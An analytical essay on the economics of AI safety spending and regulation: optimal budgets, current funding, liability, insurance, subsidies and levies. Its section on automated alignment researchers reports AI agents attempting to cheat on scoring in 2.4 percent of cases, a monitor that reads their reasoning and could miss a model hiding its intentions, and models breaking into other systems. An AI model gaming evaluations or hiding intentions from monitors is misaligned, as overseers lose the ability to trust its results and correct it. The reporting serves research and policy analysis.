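where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones starts with low values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for v. Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

#### How the answer depends on effectiveness

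The full model also specifies how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how fast spending removes it. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Even under this pessimistic assumption, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

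The share is so high because the first dollar of safety spending is worth about $4.23 in expected life. With that number, the condition for the best share becomes

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

Both sides of the equation equal about 3 when s is 0.158. If the first dollar spent on safety were worth less than a dollar, the best share would be zero.

| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP per year |
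|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the total risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away, not 10 | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

As safety spending becomes more effective, the best share to spend on it rises at first and then falls. There is less reason to spend when money does little to reduce the danger, and when it does a lot, a smaller budget removes most of the danger.

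With the other numbers unchanged, the best share to spend falls to zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, or if the total risk is below about 0.24 percent. So someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a thousand can accept Jones's method and still conclude that the country should spend nothing.

Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Those shares of runs depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't show how likely each result is in reality.

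Fewer than 2 percent of the model's runs gave an optimal budget between zero and 1 percent of GDP. The rest gave either zero or more than 1 percent. This result comes partly from the formula for risk, in which the first billion dollars reduces risk barely more than the hundredth billion does. In the main case, the return on an extra dollar halves only once the country is spending 10 percent of GDP every year. Real safety research probably has a few excellent projects and many weaker ones, and a formula that reflected this could easily favour a budget of a few tens of billions of dollars.

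In slides from August 2025, Jones also called a more modest figure, a third of 1 percent of GDP or about $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify". He doesn't settle what the money should buy, but he mentions slowing AI development as one possibility. His Covid comparison counts lost output as spending, so some of the $100 billion could be income that companies give up by slowing down.

### The case without Jones's model

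Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the method that American agencies use for road safety. They ask whether one package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would be worth its cost, which they project at less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit to Americans in four steps:

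1. At least five-ninths of the world's people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

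The benefit exceeds the cost even with these cautious numbers. With mid-range values for a life and for the discount rate, and the 0.5-point reduction they think more likely, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley count only deaths among Americans, so their argument does not depend on caring about people not yet born. They see this as a strength, because voters would reject extreme sacrifices for distant generations. They also note that some measures too expensive for one country would be worthwhile if several shared the cost.

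AI safety and governance take up at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, or $1 billion a year. Donors have already promised more than that in 2026. The chapter therefore isn't evidence that AI safety needs hundreds of billions, although people sometimes cite it alongside Jones. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 65,000.

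Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending would reduce risk. In Jones's main case, $400 billion over a decade would cut the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole package. Neither figure comes from measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

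### What the world spends now

Nobody publishes a total for AI safety spending. The table gives a rough range for 2026, based on figures available in November.

| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and donors | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Governments | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Developers' own work | $0.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Total | $1.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

The high figure for donors is the total that the large funders planned to commit in 2026, plus the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. The low figure is closer to what grantees can spend this year. It includes about $400 million from Coefficient Giving, whose grants mostly run for several years, and roughly half of what the other funders planned, because some of that money is for later years or other causes.

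The government figures combine the British institute's budget of about $83 million with smaller programmes in Britain, Canada and the European Union. The upper end allows for American and Asian spending that is hard to trace. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data study on LessWrong, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, philanthropy has since moved well ahead again.

The range for developers is mostly guesswork. It is based on the assumption that three companies each spend as much on computing as Anthropic, about $18 billion a year, and that 1 to 5 percent goes to safety. It leaves out salaries and every other developer, including those in China. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, puts developers' internal spending at $400 million to $700 million in 2025, growing by 40 to 50 percent a year. At that rate, spending in 2026 would be roughly $0.6 billion to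 $1 billion, which is within the range, but no developer's accounts can confirm either estimate.

Grant records miss much of this work. *A genealogy of AI safety* traced only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, though Anthropic alone has published many papers on the subject. The table also leaves out the roughly $268 million in venture capital that the study counted in safety startups, because those investors expect a return.

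The total has been growing quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024, and about $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

#### The size of the gap

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school, in which Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The $310 billion is about 70 to 240 times the estimate of worldwide safety spending in 2026, and the $100 billion in Jones's slides is about 20 to 80 times that estimate. Both budgets are for the United States alone, so the gap would be wider if other rich countries also paid.

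*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises Jones's paper and claims that the funding gap is more than a thousandfold. On the 2026 estimate, the gap is that large when measured against the 15.8 percent in Jones's main case, but about a hundredfold against the 1 percent figure.

Goldman Sachs projects $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The world spends 13 to 46 cents on safety for every $100 of the worldwide total. Jones's 1 percent of U.S. GDP would be more than half of the American investment, so it would change the industry's costs, and no foundation could pay for it.

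### What another dollar would buy

A large gap between actual and ideal spending doesn't show that the next billion would be well spent. In both calculations, the value of a life comes from decades of research on what people pay to avoid danger, but the estimated effect of spending is a judgement. Measuring that effect would require a record of what past grants achieved, and because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, nobody can check whether spending has made catastrophes less frequent.

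Some safety work also helps companies deploy AI sooner, as training on human feedback did. Better monitoring could let a company use agents it would otherwise hold back. Developers may then offset part of the safety gain by moving faster. In Gan's race model, they offset about a quarter of it. With that offset, the best share to spend on safety in Jones's main case falls only from 15.8 percent to about 13 percent. It falls to zero if developers offset more than about three-quarters of the gain, and in the simplest racing game they offset all of it.

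More safety spending would still be justified if companies responded by speeding up enough to offset a fairly large share of its benefit, but not if they offset all of it. The case for more spending is stronger for work that gives companies little reason to speed up, such as independent testing, than for work that makes the product more useful.

#### Whether people are scarcer than money

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend well, given its people and organisations. The evidence on it is mixed.

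Small funders turn away good applicants for lack of money. Manifund reports that *grantmaking.ai* funded 33 of its 581 applications, although reviewers endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. Funding them at the same average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million, a small sum that is little evidence of whether the field could use billions. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave grants to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

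Larger funders keep finding more to support than they planned. Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn and Moskovitz both back, expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and now expects about $45 million. It hopes to run a round every month. But these funders may have found better projects or lowered their standards, and they haven't published the results that would show which.

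Coefficient's recruitment post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. It argues that most of that money is held up because very few advisers can find and check projects. By mid-October Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, so it may have filled its vacancies.

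Organisations can grow fast when they have money. BlueDot Impact went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. *A genealogy of AI safety* identifies 2024 as a record year for founding new organisations. BlueDot and the investment firm Entrepreneurs First announced a programme for new founders in October 2026. But a new organisation needs a leader, and each experienced researcher who starts one leaves a team that must replace them.

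Doubling or tripling the 2026 total over a few years therefore looks feasible. It also appears worthwhile by Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic, in which an extra $3 billion a year for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 21,000. There is no evidence in the hiring or grant figures that the field could spend $100 billion a year on research, and even the donations expected from AI shareholders, a small fraction of that amount, would test its capacity.

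### Buying research with computing power

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, funders could pay for computing where they can't hire people. Anthropic has tested this twice.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the earlier test, in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model was no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it had learned as much as it would have from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant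 improvement.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten faults in small open models, including flattery, deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

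The best methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults, including on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

#### How fair the comparison with people was

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical safety and a published paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the researchers cost $150 an hour.

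Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the AI researchers could try again after every result, while the people couldn't test an idea and revise it. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150 attempts, so its score was partly due to luck.

One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between the automated and human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, it shows the automated researchers closing 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

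Runs that the researchers started from a human idea did no better than runs in which Claude chose its own direction, which suggests that human guidance adds little on this kind of task. People still chose the faults and decided what to measure, so the result doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

#### What the study leaves open

Claude could improve only what a test could score. Researchers have no good tests for rare or new faults, and some important problems, such as supervising a system whose work nobody can check, have no simple score. Good test results may also mean less than they seem to. After its models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic wrote that finding the most worrying behaviour before release "remains challenging".

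All ten winning methods for fixing the faults also made the model worse at following detailed instructions, and for five faults its score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company might not accept such a loss in a product it sells.

The AI systems doing the research also tried to cheat, and a monitor caught attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Most were reruns of the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none produced a method that the study reported as a winner. The monitor relied partly on reading Claude's reasoning, so it might miss cheating by a more capable model that hid its intentions.

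In a further test closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours it raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is encouraging, but the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 used to improve the model, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through further training.

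At the earlier study's $22 an hour, $100 million would buy about 4.5 million hours of automated research, or as many hours as more than 2,000 people work in a year. Nobody has enough well-defined safety problems ready to fill that time. Money can now buy many attempts at a problem once someone has written a good test for it, so the scarce people are those who can write the tests and judge the results. Funders should probably pay for these people first, especially because developers have a reason to make their own tests too easy.

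## Laws that would make developers pay more for safety

Even generous donors spend little compared with what developers spend on computing, so economists and lawyers have asked how laws could make developers spend more on safety. A law can require a developer to spend a minimum amount on safety or to meet a minimum standard. It can also make the developer pay for the harm it causes, or change the price of safety work through subsidies and taxes.

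### A minimum share for safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in Science in 2024) contains the best-known proposal for a spending floor, which is that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third of what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be almost $2 billion, or almost $4 billion a year. That is close to the high estimate of worldwide safety spending in 2026.

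A legal minimum for safety spending appeals to people worried about a race between AI developers because it would bind every developer, so none could gain an advantage by refusing to spend. The closest thing to a trial in AI is OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge, which had no agreed method for counting what went toward it.

American health insurance offers a better test. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on medical care and improving its quality. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that insurers below the minimum met it by paying out more in claims while premiums stayed the same, though Congress had hoped they would charge less. An AI developer could likewise meet a minimum for safety spending by spending more without gaining much safety, or by relabelling work it already does.

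#### What a floor does in a race

In Gan's model of three racing labs, a law can set the share of computing power that every lab gives to safety. Each lab still chooses how much to put into capability research, and customers get the rest.

| Required safety share | Capability research share when labs race | Risk of catastrophe when labs race | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
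| 5% (starting point) | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A 25 percent floor cuts the risk by about 21 points. The common rule in the last column, which sets one research share for every lab, cuts it by about 70 points. But the common rule also lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to more than five years. By Gan's formulas, labs under the 25 percent floor would finish in about 16 months.

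Labs offset part of the floor's effect by racing faster. If they had kept research at 50 percent, the risk under the same formulas would be about 46 percent, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. That 46 percent is about the same as the risk under Gan's common rule when the rule may delay the finish by at most a year.

The 53.6 percent figure depends on an odd feature of the model, which leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. Racing labs with a 25 percent safety share therefore put the other 75 percent into research and nothing into serving customers. A real developer needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips, so it would probably speed up less, and a floor might work better than it does in the table.

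The wording of the floor would matter too. A lab that uses 75 percent of its computing for capability research and 25 percent for safety would satisfy a rule about total computing but break the one Bengio and colleagues proposed, because safety would be only a quarter of its research. Their floor of one third of research allows at most two dollars of capability research for each dollar of safety research, so it would also slow capability research a little.

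#### Taking the computing power from the right place, at the right time

In a companion paper, Gan models a single regulated lab that needs more computing power for safety and can take it from customers or from capability research. If the lab keeps capability research at 50 percent of its computing power and raises safety from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking the difference from customers, the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. A schedule that puts more computing power into safety early lowers the risk to 51 percent with the same total loss of service to customers. Under that schedule, safety starts with more than a third of computing power and tapers to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway along Gan's scale, about 15 months into the 18-month takeoff. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, so a floor that stays at one percentage reduces risk less than it could.

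Whether a lab should take the computing power from customers or from capability research depends partly on how much research already uses. In Gan's main case, taking it from capability research is cheaper once that research uses more than about 64 percent of the lab's computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

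Checking whether developers meet a floor on safety research is harder than designing the floor. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but not whether an experiment serves safety or capability, and some serve both. Gan tested 13 assumptions about how safety research works. A fixed rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the best available choice in the ten cases where safety work didn't also advance capability. In the main example, the worst shortfall across all 13 was 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether safety work speeds up capability would have eliminated that shortfall, but knowing how productive safety work is would not have reduced it. A regulator planning a floor should therefore learn to classify research before it tries to measure results.

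### A minimum standard of safety

A standard sets what a model must achieve and lets the developer find the cheapest way to do it. If somebody can write a good test for the standard, relabelling other spending as safety spending won't help a developer pass it.

Tsoy considers safety standards for the supply chain where travel agencies build chatbots on one provider's model. A standard has no effect if it is below the level of safety the agencies already choose. A higher standard makes the finished chatbots safer, and the provider doesn't cut its own safety training. However, profits can fall, and a strict standard may cause agencies to give up AI or force the provider out of the market.

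A moderate standard for the provider can also raise the industry's total profit. In the earlier example, the provider captured half of each agency's gain and collected a quarter as many examples as would have been best for the industry. By Tsoy's formulas, the law could require up to four times as many examples as the provider collected before the industry's total profit began to fall. The provider would earn less, so it might still oppose the rule.

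#### How a weak standard can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a more worrying result. Their model has one developer and one firm that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use, such as a hospital chatbot. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The developer then does some safety work, and the firm adds more. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

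The simplest version of the model sets every cost and revenue constant to 1. If the two split the revenue equally, the equations give these results:

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

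With no rule, the firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer does. If the developer stopped its safety work, the product would be half as safe and the developer would lose half its revenue. Once the law requires the firm to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, the developer can stop, because the firm must make up the difference or leave the market. The developer saves money, the firm loses almost all its profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it would be without the law.

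Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect however the two split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The danger is greatest when the developer takes most of the revenue. The effect disappears if the standard is at least as high as the safety the market already provides.

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect: with a suitable standard for each company, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. Both would like to commit to this much safety work, but without a law either could gain by doing less. Businesses might therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

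#### Why the two models disagree

The agencies in Tsoy's model already make up for any safety training the provider skips, so a weak rule gives the provider no new chance to leave the work to them. The timing of payment also differs. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training its AI model, and agencies pay less if they have more work left to do themselves. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the revenue split is fixed before the developer decides how much safety work to do. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simpler costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

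Buying access to a model by the month is probably closer to Tsoy's case, and a long revenue-sharing partnership is closer to the other. Lawmakers don't need to settle which is more common, because setting a standard for both the developer and the firms that build on its model raises safety in both economic models. Neither result is much evidence about catastrophes, and both economic models assume that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation.

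#### What lawmakers have tried

New laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish plans for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that these laws share enough requirements for Congress to adopt them nationally. But a developer can publish a weak plan and follow it. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the federal government to set minimum standards for these plans, with independent checks on whether developers meet them.

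The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed one proposed federal framework and found that it did not define "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term. There are no agreed ways to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the framework, a government centre would develop these measures later with the companies it measures. The institute also warned that if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal tests were ready, developers might face no working rules for a while.

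### Liability and insurance

Liability lets a developer choose its own precautions, and it makes a precaution that prevents $50 million of expected harm worth up to $50 million to the developer. The developer also knows more than a regulator about which precautions would work.

Courts have started to apply existing law to AI products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, and treated the company's app as a product under product liability law. Lawmakers have made less progress on liability laws written specifically for AI. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims.

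The weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 trillion, and releasing a model carries two risks:

- a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage;
- a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage, roughly a million deaths at $10 million each.

The expected harm is $10 million from the accident plus $1 billion from the catastrophe. The developer would lose at most $1 trillion in the catastrophe, so it expects to pay $10 million plus $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that removed both risks would prevent $1.01 billion in expected harm but save the company only $110 million, so the company would lose money in expectation by buying it.

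#### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, because nobody could collect full damages afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can afford, and the same conduct also risked a harm too large to pay for or insure, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. Weil would drop the usual requirement that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. He also favours compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which victims needn't prove carelessness.

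In the example above, the developer does not pay for $900 million of the expected harm. The smaller accident happens one time in ten, so a court would have to add $9 billion to the damages each time to make the developer's expected bill match the expected harm. The $300 million safeguard would then be well worth buying.

The $9 billion punitive award would be 90 times the damage the accident did. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so the full amount would be very hard to defend. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, with each side's experts disagreeing by a factor of a thousand. And the scheme works only if a smaller accident with the same cause is likely to come first, because a developer whose model is harmless until it does something disastrous would never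 pay the award.

#### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could help with damages that a company can't afford, because an insurer can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Recently, though, insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, began offering insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

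In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That protects a business from a bad chatbot, a kind of risk customers already pay to avoid. Developers have much less cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought insurance of up to $300 million against AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is very small for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

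The Price-Anderson Act makes the American nuclear industry insure a risk that no insurer would take on alone. Each reactor operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to watch each other's safety. But the law also limits what the industry pays, so the public could bear the cost of a larger disaster. A similar scheme for AI would have fewer contributors, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, compared with more than 90 American reactors.

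### Subsidies

In Tsoy's model, doubling the cost of accidents through fines has the same effect on a travel agency's safety training as paying half its training bill. If safety improves in proportion to the amount of training, either policy makes the agency train 41 percent more and have 29 percent fewer accidents. Fines reduce profits and may discourage firms from using AI. Subsidies increase profits but cost taxpayers money, part of which a government could recover by taxing the companies that benefit. If the provider trains so much that agencies do no training of their own, the subsidy should go to the provider.

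Subsidies are riskier when developers are racing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may also make its system harder to keep safe, and a disaster hurts everyone.

The effect of cheaper computing on safety depends on three numbers. The first, α, measures how fast safety improves with computing power, and β measures how fast performance improves with it. The third, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β, and otherwise increases it.

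Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line for θ is 1, and a subsidy leads a developer to double its computing for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 percent, even though the developer uses twice as much computing for safety. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Researchers who expect each generation of models to be much harder to control than the last should also expect subsidized computing to make a disaster more likely.

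A small subsidy to one developer can be worse than none because it may intensify the race. A very large one works in the model because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. That result assumes that nobody values getting powerful AI sooner for its own sake, and the subsidy requires a government to choose which developer wins.

Subsidising a safety-conscious developer can also backfire if it is only somewhat more careful than its rival. The rival may respond by taking less care, which can lower overall safety. Jensen and colleagues found their results by solving many numerical examples and did not prove them in general.

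Much of the trouble in the model arises because developers can use the cheap computing for anything. A government could instead give computing time to universities and nonprofits that aren't in the race, or give it to developers only for particular safety experiments. With the second option, the government would again face the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research.

A more ambitious form of public spending is a government AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described by UChicago Harris, such a project can reduce the danger by encouraging private firms to slow down. They also find that limiting the number of firms and then supporting the ones that remain can help.

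### A charge on developers

A levy would take money from developers and let somebody else spend it on safety. Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund the research. A charge of 1 percent on the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects Americans to invest in AI in 2026 would raise $5.8 billion, more than the high estimate of worldwide safety spending that year.

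A levy, unlike a floor, takes the decision about what counts as safety away from developers. An independent body could spend the money on work that companies neglect, such as research on deceptive models, and publish the results for every developer to use. But the levy would also raise the price of computing, which in Jensen and colleagues' model helps when θ is high and hurts when it is low. UChicago Harris reports a similar warning about restricting resources when there are few firms. A levy of 1 percent would probably be too small for the higher price to help or hurt much.

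Governments don't always spend the money a levy raises. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent storage site for their waste. The fund grew to more than $40 billion, but the government never opened a site and stopped collecting the fee in 2014. An AI levy would need people who can spend it well, and they are already scarce.

### The White House Accord and the limits of audits

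Gan uses the White House Accord as an example of safety commitments that don't limit speed. The companies that signed it promised controls and audits, but they can still put as much computing power as they like into capability research. In Gan's model, an audit doesn't change how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a racing lab will accept the delay. According to the Accord's text, its promises might later become law, but Gan argues that compulsory audits would still let each lab choose its own speed.

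Audits can still lower the risk, as Gan accepts. If audits push labs to do more safety work, the effect should resemble that of a spending floor. If audits make safety research more productive, labs respond by racing faster, but this cancels only about 26 to 34 percent of the gain. So an audit that changes what developers do would keep most of its benefit. The model can't show whether the Accord's audits will do that, because it doesn't include monitoring or oversight.

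Audits might also help firms slow down together, an effect Gan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, firms can do this only if each notices quickly when the other speeds up. An auditor could provide that information, but the Accord doesn't require firms to publish what their auditors find.

A rule on speed would need careful drafting to comply with competition law. According to Gan, American officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting rather than banning them outright. That makes a joint safety standard easier to defend than an agreement on prices. Cautious company lawyers would probably still want Congress to pass the rule.

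### Incumbents and foreign rivals

A new safety law may protect the companies that already lead the market. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion a year, but 10% from a start-up with $50 million. Spending floors and levies are fairer in this respect because they rise with a developer's budget. Compulsory insurance could be the hardest on new developers, since they have no safety record to show an insurer.

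Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as Illinois does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, discusses applying the rules to any company whose total yearly spending on AI research or total computing power exceeds a threshold. This would cover a large developer that keeps its most dangerous model private, but it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

It is reasonable to suspect that big developers want regulation to keep others out, but they may also want it because, in the racing models, common rules can leave every developer better off. In most of those models, a law that drove out a few competitors would make the race safer. But customers would pay more and a few companies would have even greater power, so a voter might reasonably oppose such a law.

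Developers also object that a national law would give foreign companies the lead. A floor on safety spending doesn't slow the racing labs in Gan's model at all, and a 1 percent levy would barely slow a real lab. The objection is stronger against a common limit on capability research, which would slow labs by years and leave a Chinese developer free to carry on.

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Under such a deal, neither country would need to fear that the other was cutting corners to get ahead. The plan sets a monthly limit on risk and minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research done in the open. Each government would have to trust its checks on the other's data centres, and both would have the same difficulty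 telling safety research from capability research. Without a deal, the easiest measures for lawmakers to pass will be those that don't slow AI development, and in Gan's model those measures leave most of the danger in place.
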